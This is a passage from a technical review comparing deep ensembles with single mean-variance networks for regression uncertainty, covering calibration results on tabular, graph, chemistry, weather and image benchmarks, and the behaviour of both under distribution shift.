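*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) illustrates how definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Its example is a learner with two plausible models left, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models still plausible, it is close to its minimum. A third definition uses distance from the training data, so it depends on where the input lies. The paper also discusses the error of a straight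 line fitted to curved data. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't reduce it, while others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it.

Young shows that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the standard way of measuring it. Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more training data removes, but it is measured by how much we would learn about the target if we knew the true model. For the hidden bit, all of the uncertainty is epistemic according to the measure, and none of it is according to the definition. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

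Even researchers who accept disagreement as the definition have to choose a formula. Fishkov and colleagues derive one from each proper scoring rule. Squared error leads to the variance of the means (or twice that, depending on how one sets up the approximation). One version for the log score averages the following over all pairs of members i and j:

½ · [(σ_j² + (μ_i − μ_j)²) / σ_i² − 1]

The log-score version is 0.005 for the ordinary input and 4.5 for the strange one. If every member predicted a variance of 36 at the strange input instead of 4, the variance of the means would still be 18, but the log-score version would drop to 0.5, because the same differences between means matter less when the predicted noise is larger. The log-score version also counts disagreement about the noise, which the variance of the means ignores. If two members predict the same mean but variances of 1 and 9,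 the variance of the means is zero and the log-score version is 0.89. The two formulas can therefore rank the same inputs differently.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often increase together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite image classification results in which rankings by the two estimates had correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. Those results use entropies instead of variances, so they may not carry over to regression, but they are a reason not to expect a clean separation.

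### What it costs

Five networks need five times the computation and memory of one, both for training and for every prediction, although they can train in parallel. Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five. The extra computation and memory are trivial for a model trained on 26,362 flat sales, but prohibitive for a chemistry model trained on 100 million molecules. Some variants get several predictions from one training run. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random hidden units at prediction time, so repeated predictions differ. Snapshot ensembles save copies of a network at several points in its training. Last-layer ensembles share everything but the output layer. All three reduce the computation needed for training, but their members usually stay in one basin of the loss or share most of their features, so their predictions tend to differ less than those of separately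 trained networks.

BatchEnsemble needs barely more memory than a single network. All members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales that layer's inputs and outputs with its own two lists of numbers. For five members and a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million. The evidence is mixed on whether the members differ enough from each other. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that they were nearly identical on image tasks, while Blørstad and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble roughly matched a deep ensemble on tables of numbers. But when Blørstad and colleagues tested on unfamiliar Californian houses, the disagreement between members was 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble.

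## How do single probabilistic networks and ensembles compare in experiments?

The paper that introduced deep ensembles contains the experiment that best separates the effect of the training loss from that of using several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units on ten public data sets. They compared squared-error ensembles of five and ten networks, a single mean-variance network, and a deep ensemble of five mean-variance networks. For most data sets, they repeated the training on 20 random training-test splits.

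### Changing the loss and adding networks

The table gives the test NLL for seven of the data sets. The last column is an estimate of how the five squared-error networks would have scored with a constant noise term, a correction that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not try.

| Data | Five squared-error networks | Ten squared-error networks | One mean-variance network | Deep ensemble of five | Five squared-error networks plus constant noise (estimate) |
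|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 2.55 |
| Strength of concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Energy use of buildings | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Simulated robot arm | 2.12 | 0.11 | −1.11 | −1.20 | −1.1 |
| Power plant output | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Protein structure | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 2.92 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 | – |

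On Boston house prices, replacing five squared-error networks with one mean-variance network lowered the average negative log-likelihood from 17.28 to 2.55. Adding four more mean-variance networks lowered it to 2.41. The first change multiplied the geometric mean of the density assigned to the observed prices by about 2.5 million, and the second multiplied it by 1.15. The pattern was the same on the protein data, where the average negative log-likelihood was 40.98 for five squared-error networks, 2.87 for one mean-variance network and 2.83 for five.

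Doubling the squared-error ensemble from five to ten networks lowered its loss a lot, even though the spread of the predictions may be the wrong measure of uncertainty. The loss fell because five networks sometimes agree by chance, and the squared error is then divided by a tiny variance. If the members' predictions scatter like draws from a Gaussian, one over the estimated variance is on average 2 times too large with five members and 1.29 times too large with ten. The loss should therefore fall by a factor of about 1.6, and it did on the Boston, power plant and protein data. The same calculation suggests that even an unlimited number of squared-error networks would have a loss of roughly 20 on the protein data.

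The exception is the naval data, where all four methods scored about the same and the ten squared-error networks had the lowest loss. These data come from a simulator of a ship's engine, so the targets probably contain almost no noise. The errors then come mostly from the networks themselves, and the disagreement between networks can be close to the size of those errors.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also checked calibration on the data set of songs and their release years. The 80% intervals computed from the spread of five squared-error networks' predictions contained only 20% of the true years, while the deep ensemble's intervals were close to their stated coverage. If the errors were Gaussian, the spread of the five networks would have been about a fifth as wide as needed. The ensemble's typical error was 8.9 years, so the standard deviation of the five networks' predictions would have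 been under 2 years.

Training on log-likelihood reduced accuracy on some datasets. On the building data, the root mean squared error was 1.61 for five squared-error networks and 2.09 for the deep ensemble. The errors were 4.49 and 4.71 on the protein data, and 5.73 and 6.03 on the concrete data, although the concrete difference is well within the variation between splits. On the yacht data, the deep ensemble was more accurate, with an error of 1.58 against 2.78. That dataset is very small, so 40 passes through it may have been too few for squared-error training to converge.

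Using five mean-variance networks instead of one hardly changed the accuracy. The error went from 3.17 to 3.28 on the Boston housing prices and from 4.10 to 4.11 on the power plant data. The deep ensemble's lower NLL must therefore have come mostly from its variances.

### A fairer squared-error ensemble

The squared-error ensembles in this experiment had no noise term, so their intervals left out the scatter of the targets around the networks' estimates. A user who needed intervals could easily do better by adding a constant:

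σ²(x) = v(x) + τ²

Here v(x) is the spread at input x, and the user fits a single number, τ², by minimising the log-likelihood loss on held-out data.

We can estimate the effect of this from the reported errors. If the spread is small compared with τ², the best τ is close to the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the ensemble's mean, and the average loss is log(RMSE) + 1.42. For Boston prices the RMSE was 3.09, which gives a loss of 2.55, the same as the single mean-variance network's. This estimate is slightly too low because we chose τ using the test errors instead of separate held-out data. We can't make the estimate for the naval data because the reported RMSE rounds to zero.

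On five of the six other data sets, the estimate is within 0.06 of the single mean-variance network. So nearly all of the gap on those five in the original experiment comes from the missing noise term, and very little from the mean-variance network's ability to vary its variance with the input. On the sixth, the building data, a variance that depends on the input raises the log-likelihood by about 0.29, or a third more density. The deep ensemble beats the estimate on all six, by 0.04 to 0.5.

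The experiment therefore shows conclusively that the raw spread of predictions from networks trained with squared error is a bad predictive variance on noisy data, but it gives much weaker evidence that log-likelihood training beats squared-error training followed by a sensible correction.

### Mapping forests

The raw spread did just as badly in a recent study of forests. In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, Young and Keshav (2026) predicted how much plant matter stands on each patch of land. A NASA laser instrument in orbit measures this only at scattered spots about 25 metres across, so a model has to fill in the rest of the map from satellite images. The main test used about 145,000 measurements from Guaviare, a region of Colombia on the edge of the Amazon. Young and Keshav left map tiles next to the test tiles out of the training data, because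 neighbouring patches of forest are similar and including them would have made the test too easy.

The experiment used five networks trained on squared error and five trained on log-likelihood, and was repeated with ten random seeds. Each test error was then divided by its predicted standard deviation. If the predicted standard deviations are right, these ratios have a standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Standard deviation of the ratios | Within 1σ (ideal 68.3%) | Within 2σ (ideal 95.4%) | Within 3σ (ideal 99.7%) | Training time |
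|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error ensemble | 10.26 | 41.8% | 69.8% | 82.3% | 928 s |
| Deep ensemble | 1.76 | 71.4% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 1,435 s |
| Neural process | 1.00 | 79.1% | 94.1% | 98.0% | 146 s |

The squared-error ensemble's standard deviations were reasonable for many patches and far too small for others. If all of them had been about ten times too small, only 8% of observations would have fallen within one standard deviation of the prediction, but 41.8% did. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor would therefore not fix the problem, whereas adding a noise term would raise the smallest variances most.

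The deep ensemble was much better but still had too many large misses. Its intervals covered slightly more than the expected 68.3% of observations at one standard deviation and too few at two and three, which is typical of errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The two ensembles were about equally accurate. The log-likelihood ensemble explained 73.4% of the variation and the squared-error ensemble explained 71.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds.

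The neural process is a single model that also outputs a Gaussian and learns from a loss based on log-likelihood. It was better calibrated than the deep ensemble and took a tenth of the training time. But its inputs include the nearby laser measurements, so it can widen its prediction when these vary a lot. The ensemble's members can't do this because they never see those measurements, a difference that has nothing to do with the number of networks. The study didn't test a plain mean-variance network, so we can't tell what the other four members of the deep ensemble contributed.

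Another of Young and Keshav's baselines tests the fairer comparison. A random forest is also a collection of squared-error models, and its raw spread gave ratios with a standard deviation of 6.96. Young and Keshav also combined the forest with a statistical model of its residual errors, which uses the distance to nearby measurements both to adjust the predictions and to estimate their uncertainty. The standard deviation of the ratios fell to 0.98, as good as the neural process. The improvement came from a better source for the variance rather than better means, since the share of the variation explained was 0.724 without the adjustment and 0.723 with it, against 0.747 for the neural process.

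### Energies of atoms

Squared-error ensembles are easier to justify in chemistry, where they are used for interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. The training values come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so they contain practically no noise. *Deep Ensembles vs. Committees for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural-Network Force Fields* (2023) notes that all the uncertainty in its data is therefore, strictly speaking, epistemic. A squared-error ensemble, which this field calls a committee, doesn't need a noise term here, but it can still miss errors that all its members share.

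That paper compares committees of ten with deep ensembles and with bagging. It builds the ten members of a committee into one model and trains them in a single run, with little loss of accuracy. It also averages the deep ensemble differently, weighting each member's mean by the inverse of its predicted variance. This weighting is best if the members' errors are independent, but networks trained on the same calculations are likely to share many of their errors.

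In a broader comparison cited by *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), Tan, Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues (2023) tested an ensemble against three kinds of single network, including the mean-variance network, on small organic molecules, ammonia and silica glass. The single networks did not consistently beat the ensemble, and no method was best on every measure. The mean-variance network did well only for arrangements of atoms similar to the training data. The ensemble generalised better and kept simulations more stable.

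These results are a good reason for chemists to keep using ensembles, but they don't carry over to flat prices, where most of the uncertainty is noise. In noise-free data, the mean-variance network's variance output can only reflect the network's own errors on the training data, while the ensemble's disagreement is closer to what the chemist wants to know.

### Graph networks

The strongest evidence that ensembling can add very little comes from networks that work on graphs, such as road maps, molecules or linked web pages. In these networks, each node repeatedly updates its features using those of its neighbours, which is called message passing. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) compared single networks with deep ensembles of five networks on eight data sets, four of them for regression. All the regression networks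 had a variance output and were trained on log-likelihood.

The table shows three of the regression problems: Artnetviews, Chameleon (a network of Wikipedia pages) and a 5% sample of the molecules in QM9. The calibration error is zero for a perfect model.

| Data | NLL, one network | NLL, five | RMSE, one | RMSE, five | Calibration error, one | Calibration error, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
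| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 1.113 | 1.086 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Chameleon | 0.868 | 0.749 | 1.215 | 1.132 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| QM9 sample | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

The deep ensembles typically assigned about 5% higher probability density to the test values than a single network did. The gain on Chameleon was about 14%, with a wide margin of error. In the computer vision results that Vieira and colleagues use for comparison, the gain is about 20%. On Vieira and colleagues' own classification problems, the gain was under 1%, and ensembles of ten gave much the same results as ensembles of five.

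To find out where the gain came from, they built two hybrids that both used the ensemble's mean. One paired it with the variance of a single randomly chosen member, and the other with the members' average variance, leaving out their disagreement. On Artnetviews and the QM9 sample, both hybrids had almost the same NLL as the full ensemble. So the gain there came from a slightly more accurate mean, and the disagreement contributed practically nothing. In the small 2017-era networks of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, by contrast, ensembling improved the variances but barely improved the mean.

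The disagreement contributed so little because the members computed almost the same function. Averaging the weights of all five into one network generally gave worse predictions than a single member, so their weights did differ.

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Message passing makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes, and all members fit the same training nodes. Their deviations from the ensemble's mean are therefore close to zero at the training nodes and can't grow quickly between neighbours. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all links in the graph, of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. If every member fits the training nodes exactly, then

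total disagreement ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

where ρ is the average energy of the members' predictions, E is the lowest energy that any predictions fitting the training nodes could have, and λ is larger when the remaining nodes are closely connected to training nodes.

Suppose three sensors stand in a row along a road, and the outer two have known speeds of 50 and 52 km/h. If a network predicts x for the middle sensor, the energy is (x − 50)² + (52 − x)², which has a minimum of 2 at x = 51. For this graph, λ is 2, the number of links at the middle sensor. If the trained networks' predictions have an average energy of 2.5, their variance at the middle sensor is at most (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25, which is a standard deviation of at most 0.5 km/h. This limit depends on how smooth the networks' predictions are, not on the actual speed of cars at the middle sensor.

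The worst case in the study by Vieira and colleagues was a real road network, where models had to fill in traffic speeds between sensors. A single graph network had an NLL of 2.51 and a deep ensemble 2.39, both worse than the 1.37 of a trivial model that predicted the same Gaussian everywhere, although their means were more accurate. The single network was badly overconfident, and ensembling did almost nothing to correct this. A Bayesian version of the network reached 1.32. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes speeds vary smoothly along the roads, did best with 0.98.

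### Weather models that use both

According to *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), the first machine-learned ensemble weather forecasts mostly came from sets of squared-error models, and researchers then turned to training models on probabilistic objectives. FGN, a global weather model from Google DeepMind, combines the two approaches by separately training several networks on a probabilistic objective. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) use random noise inside each network to represent aleatoric uncertainty and differences between the networks to represent epistemic uncertainty.

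FGN makes a 15-day forecast as follows:

1. Choose one of four networks, which started from different random weights.
2. Draw 32 random numbers and feed them into the normalisation layers throughout the network, where they slightly change how it computes.
3. Predict the weather six hours ahead from the two most recent states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random numbers, but with the same network, until day 15.

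Each network produces 14 forecasts, for a total of 56. FGN has the structure of a deep ensemble, but its members are trained with a proper score other than log-likelihood, the fair CRPS on pairs of forecasts. The fair CRPS assumes that all forecasts are independent draws from one distribution. Forecasts from the same network tend to be more alike than forecasts from different networks, so Alet and colleagues use the standard CRPS to evaluate the 56 together.

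FGN clearly outperformed GenCast, the strongest earlier model, on most measures. Each network took 490 chip-days to train, but once trained it produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using four networks, because each one has about 180 million weights, compared with about 57 million for GenCast, and the two models also differ in their loss and time step.

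Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) make a more direct comparison in *U-Cast*. They first trained a network to make a single forecast, then briefly retrained it on the CRPS, switching off random hidden units to produce different forecasts. They did the retraining four times with different random seeds and compared one of the resulting models with all four together. The table gives the CRPS (lower is better) for geopotential at a pressure of 500 hPa, which describes the large-scale weather pattern, and for the east–west wind near the ground.

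| Model | Geopotential, 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | Wind, 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One U-Cast model | 20.3 | 55.2 | 256 | 0.349 | 0.61 | 1.55 |
| Four U-Cast models | 19.6 | 53.5 | 253 | 0.345 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| GenCast | 20.2 | 54.3 | 254 | 0.332 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Physics-based ensemble | 22.4 | 58.3 | 262 | 0.406 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Using four models improved the score by between 0.6% and 3.4%, with the largest gains on short forecasts of geopotential. That is useful when the leading models are this close, but small compared with the gap between a single U-Cast model and the physics-based ensemble. Fully separate training would probably help more, because all four models started from the same trained network and were trained separately for only the last 8 of 108 passes through the data.

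Earlier forecasters who switched off random hidden units got forecasts that were too similar to one another. Rühling Cachay and colleagues argue that this happened because training objectives such as squared error don't reward spread. With the CRPS, the same method gave fairly well-calibrated forecasts. Their explanation also applies to an ensemble of separate networks trained with squared error, because nothing in that training makes the spread of the forecasts the right size.

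Other groups have built similar combinations. The system in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) draws eight versions of a network's weights from a learned distribution and runs each with six learned disturbances of the starting weather, producing 48 forecasts. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) instead makes ensembles post hoc from models that output a single forecast, which avoids the computation needed for probabilistic training.

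### Does a calibrated network still gain from an ensemble?

The graph and weather results might suggest that ensembles add little once a single network is well calibrated. For inputs like the training data, we can calculate how much they could add. Averaging the members' means lowers the squared error, compared with the members' average squared error, by the variance of those means. If the single network and the ensemble both have variances of the right size, and the noise is about the same everywhere, the ensemble multiplies the density of the observed values by the single network's RMSE divided by its own.

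| Disagreement, as a share of a single network's squared error | Gain in density |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 20% |

The 5% gain on graphs therefore corresponds to a disagreement of about a tenth of the squared error, and the 20% gain in vision to nearly a third. Blørstad and colleagues also report a disagreement of about a tenth for Californian house prices, which implies a gain of roughly 5%.

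More data should reduce disagreement among the networks, and the 2017-era results fit this. Using five mean-variance networks instead of one raised the density by 15% to 26% on the Boston, concrete and building data, which have about 1,000 rows or fewer. On the four larger sets in the table, with 8,000 to 46,000 rows, the gain was at most 9%, with none on the naval data. The Oslo flat data have 26,362 sales, so a deep ensemble would probably give only a few percent more density there than a single calibrated network. The claim is therefore about right for data sets of that size, though it is wrong for small ones.

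The claim also assumes that the single network is calibrated, and in the graph study it often wasn't. On the QM9 sample, the reported loss and calibration error both match those of a Gaussian whose standard deviation is almost three times too large. Multiplying the single network's standard deviations by one factor should have lowered its NLL from 0.83 to about 0.2, whereas ensembling it with four more networks lowered the NLL by 0.03. On the traffic data, the single network was overconfident and had an NLL of 2.51. A constant variance that matched its errors would have lowered this to about 1.2, while ensembling lowered it to 2.39. Recalibration also takes less computation than ensembling, so it should come first.

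Vieira and colleagues, Young and Keshav, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues all compared single networks with ensembles without rescaling both on the same held-out data. Their results therefore combine the gain from ensembling with the effects of any miscalibration in either model.

A larger network can be an alternative to an ensemble. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four copies of an image classifier with one wider network. The two performed almost identically and tended to improve on the same images. They conclude that ensembling is a convenient way to get a better model but doesn't provide a kind of uncertainty that a single network lacks. This evidence is from classification, and in regression a larger network's predicted variances are more likely to collapse, so they would also need to be fitted on held-out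 data.

Comparing a tuned network with an ensemble of five copies of it can also be unfair to the ensemble, because the best settings for a single network aren't always the best for an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this on four classification tasks, choosing when to stop training based on either each member's performance or the whole ensemble's. Using the ensemble's performance generally gave equal or better results. Members that overfit slightly can make a better ensemble because averaging removes some of the errors that overfitting adds.

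Gillis and Trappenberg, whose 2026 survey deals mainly with classification, still call deep ensembles the gold standard. They base this partly on how well a method recognises inputs unlike its training data. A network that is calibrated on familiar inputs can be badly wrong on these.

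## What happens on inputs unlike the training data?

A mean-variance network outputs a variance for any input, but training fits that variance only at the training points. The log-likelihood loss is a sum over those points, so if every flat in the data is smaller than 120 square metres, the loss does not depend on the variance predicted for a 320-square-metre house. Gradient descent therefore never corrects that prediction, which depends entirely on weights fitted to the smaller flats.

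### Extrapolating the variance

Many networks use piecewise linear hidden units, so beyond the data each raw output eventually follows a straight line. Suppose the raw variance output z is 0 for the largest flats in the data and rises to 5 for the house. With the exponential function, the variance is 148 times as large for the house as for those flats. If z instead falls to −5, the variance is 148 times smaller. With softplus, it is about 7 times larger or 100 times smaller. The slope depends on how the noise changed among the largest flats, which has little to do with how wrong the predicted mean will be for the house.

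On inputs unlike the training data, the predicted variance can collapse to zero or explode. Both occasionally happened in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), which trains networks to predict how simulated robots will move, as the robots kept reaching states that were not yet in the data. The paper adds upper and lower limits to the variance output, with a small penalty that keeps them near the largest and smallest variances predicted on the training data. The limits prevent absurd values, but they also prevent the network from predicting much more variance for an unfamiliar input than for the noisiest training input.

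Sometimes the predicted variance stays flat. Detlefsen and colleagues trained a network on points with inputs between 0 and 10, drawn from a curve whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 at the left end and 3 at the right. The network's variance didn't increase outside this range, although its mean was badly wrong there.

### Twenty points from a cubic

The toy problem in the deep-ensembles paper shows how the three ways of estimating uncertainty differ on inputs unlike the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew 20 training points from y = x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, and plotted each method's mean with a band of three standard deviations on either side. The training inputs lie between −4 and 4, so the relevant parts of the bands are those outside that range.

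A rough calculation explains the plots. At x = 4 the cubic has a value of 64 and a slope of 48. A network that continues in a straight line predicts 160 at x = 6, where the true value is 216. Suppose five networks all pass through 64 at x = 4 but leave the data with slopes of 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56, and that every variance output stays at the correct noise variance of 9. (These slopes are invented for illustration.)

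| Input | Error of the average prediction | Standard deviation, one mean-variance network | Standard deviation, squared-error ensemble | Standard deviation, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 3 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 56 | 3 | 11.3 | 11.7 |

The single network does well at the edge of the data but fails badly at x = 6, where its error is 19 standard deviations. The squared-error ensemble fails at the edge because it has no noise term, but it nearly matches the deep ensemble further out. So log-likelihood training helps mostly on familiar inputs, and having several networks helps more as inputs get further from the training data.

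Even the deep ensemble misses by almost five standard deviations at x = 6 in this example. All five networks continue in straight lines while the cubic bends upwards, so they share an error that the spread of their predictions doesn't measure. The ensemble's advantage over a single network in the published plots also depends on how far apart the members' slopes happen to be.

### Gaps between groups of data

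Unfamiliar inputs can also lie between familiar ones. Sentrum, the Oslo district without sales, is surrounded by districts with sales. Jordahn and colleagues argue that regression networks are more vulnerable in such gaps than classifiers.

A classifier that computes a score z and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), must give uncertain predictions somewhere between the two classes if its network is smooth. Smooth here means that z changes by at most some amount L per unit of distance in input space. Between a confident "no" and a confident "yes", z has to cross zero, where the probability is 50%. At a distance r from the crossing point, the probability must lie between sigmoid(−Lr) and sigmoid(Lr). With L = 2 and r = 0.5, for example, it lies between 27% and 73%.

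A mean-variance network has no such constraint. If similar flats cost 6 million kroner west of Sentrum and 4 million east of it, the predicted mean has to pass through 5 million in between, but the predicted standard deviation can stay at 0.1 million throughout. Both outputs are still smooth. A histogram output can do the same by moving its probability from one bin to the next without spreading it out.

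This argument limits a classifier's confidence only near the crossing point. At a distance of 3 in the same example, the probability can reach 99.8%, so a classifier can still be very confident about an input that resembles neither class.

An image experiment supports the argument in the case of regression. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, trained networks to count the cells in synthetic microscope images. The training images had fewer than 50 or more than 150 cells, and the test images had from 1 to 200. The researchers set a variance threshold that 5% of held-out images like the training data exceeded, and rejected every test image whose predicted variance was above it.

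About half the test images had counts that never occurred in training, yet this rule rejected only 2.5% of all test images. It should reject about that many from the other half alone, so almost none of the images with unseen counts had an unusually high predicted variance. A single threshold can miss a modest rise in variance, though, because images with many cells may have large variances anyway. The intervals were built to contain 90% of counts but contained 66%. Rejecting images based on disagreement among five networks worked somewhat better, with 8.5% of the images rejected.

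### Real shifts in images

The cell-counting task belongs to a benchmark of eight image problems, two with synthetic images and six with real ones. Each has between about 6,600 and 20,600 small training images and a single number to predict. In five of the six real problems, the test images differ from the training images in a way that could easily happen in practice:

- **Wealth from satellite images.** The training and test images come from different African countries.
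- **Heart volume from ultrasound.** The training images show the heart at the end of a contraction and the test images show it when full.
- **Size of skin lesions.** The training images come from Austria and the test images from Australia.
- **Area of cell nuclei in stained tissue.** The training and test images come from different hospitals, which prepare and stain tissue differently.
- **Area of buildings in aerial photographs.** The training images show Austin and Chicago and the test images show rural Tyrol.

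The sixth problem, the area of brain tumours in scans, uses a random split of the scans, so any shift there is small.

Gustafsson and colleagues trained the same kind of image network for every method. Before testing, they applied the conformal correction to each method, so that its intervals contained exactly 90% of the targets for held-out familiar inputs. The correction makes up for the squared-error ensemble's missing noise term, so this comparison is fairer to that ensemble than the experiments in the previous section. The table shows the share of test targets inside the corrected 90% intervals.

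| Data | Squared error, fixed width | Squared-error ensemble | One mean-variance network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cells, training counts 51–150 only | 55% | 50% | 54% | 59% |
| Wealth | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Heart volume | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Brain tumours | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Skin lesions | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| Cell nuclei | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% |
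| Buildings | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% |

Without a shift, all four methods were almost perfectly calibrated. On the real problems, no method reached 90% coverage on any data set. The conformal guarantee didn't apply, because the held-out and test images weren't exchangeable. In the second row, half the test images have counts inside the training range. If the deep ensemble's intervals still contained 90% of those counts, they contained only about 27% of the rest.

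Ensembling helped in most cases. Averaged over the six real problems, coverage was 80% for the squared-error ensemble, 79% for the deep ensemble and 76% for each of the other two methods. The deep ensemble did best on hearts, lesions and buildings, and would have been clearly ahead overall if it had not failed on cell nuclei.

Gustafsson and colleagues don't explain that failure, but their figures suggest a possible cause. On the tissue images from the new hospitals, only 0.1% of predicted variances exceeded the threshold that 5% exceed on familiar images. The network apparently predicted smaller variances on the new images even though its errors were larger. A fixed-width interval can't shrink, which may be why it did best there. The smaller variances could be partly justified if the new images were easier in some respect, but the 59% coverage suggests otherwise.

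Coverage also fell a little further each time the range of cell counts in the test images was widened. So the intervals become gradually less reliable as the inputs move away from the training data, rather than staying reliable up to some point and then failing suddenly.

### Engineering data and graphs

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is a more recent benchmark that uses tabular data instead of images. It tests 12 methods on seven data sets at three levels of shift. At the first level, the test data are a random sample. At the second, they are skewed towards one end of some physical variable but still overlap the training data. At the third, they mostly lie outside the training range. For example, a model trained only on concrete up to 28 days old has to predict the strength of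 older concrete. The table shows how many targets fell inside the 95% intervals, averaged over the data sets. NGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees that outputs a Gaussian, so it is the method in the study closest to a single mean-variance model.

| Method | No shift | Moderate shift | Moderate shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
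| Dropout at prediction time | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
| Conformal correction of quantiles | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |

Under the moderate shift, results look tolerable on average but not within subgroups. In three of the data sets, the subgroups are ranges of the shifted variable, so the subgroup with the worst results tends to be the one furthest from the training data.

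Under the severe shift, the deep ensemble's intervals were far too narrow, but their width still had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of the error, so the ensemble's members usually disagreed more where the error was larger. Multiplying the widths by a constant might make the intervals wide enough, but finding that constant would require targets from the new region, which could be used to retrain the model instead.

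The Gaussian process held up better because its variance is designed to grow with distance from the training points. How fast it grows depends on the choice of kernel, which sets how quickly the similarity between two points fades with distance. On the ship-engine data, one kernel gave intervals that contained every target but were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Kernels that did better on familiar data gave intervals that contained only 80% of targets. On the building data, the same change of kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Lawal and colleagues found that, across methods, improvements from tuning on familiar data had practically no correlation (0.04) with improvements under severe shift, as one would expect if the familiar data carry no information about the new region.

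Graph networks show the same weakness. Vieira and colleagues built shifted test sets for two of their graph problems and found that an ensemble of five networks improved only slightly on a single network, by no more than it had on the unshifted test sets. On the road network, the deep ensemble did worse than a trivial model. Its uncertainty was low nearly everywhere, even far from any sensor, and sometimes peaked at the sensors. A Gaussian process on the same roads became less certain farther from the sensors.

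### Checking whether an input is familiar

The predicted variance is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, so another approach is to measure directly how far an input is from the training data and refuse to predict when it is too far. Gustafsson and colleagues tested two such checks on their single mean-variance networks. Both use the values of the network's 512 hidden units for each image, because modelling the density of raw images is hard.

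1. Run all the training images through the trained network and store their hidden units.
2. For the density check, fit a mixture of four Gaussians to the stored values. A new image's score is its density under this mixture, and low means strange. For the distance check, the score is the image's average distance to its 10 nearest training images, and high means strange.
3. Choose the threshold so that 5% of held-out familiar images fail.
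4. Output the usual interval for images that pass and nothing for the rest.

In the table, each pair gives the coverage among the accepted images and the share of images rejected. The last column uses the predicted variance as the score.

| Data | Coverage, no check | Density check | Distance check | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, training counts 51–150 only | 54% | 89%, 46% | 86%, 43% | 69%, 31% |
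| Cells, gap in training counts | 66% | 89%, 51% | 87%, 46% | 65%, 3% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75%, 29% | 74%, 9% | 75%, 31% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 82%, 15% | 81%, 7% | 80%, 22% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 60%, 9% | 61%, 15% | 59%, 0% |
| Buildings | 70% | 77%, 35% | 65%, 16% | 73%, 29% |

On the synthetic images the density check worked almost perfectly. It rejected about half the images, which is the share with unfamiliar counts, and the intervals for the rest were calibrated again. On the real images it hardly helped. For heart volume it rejected 29% of the images and raised coverage by only two percentage points. On buildings the distance check made coverage worse, so it must have rejected images on which the network did relatively well.

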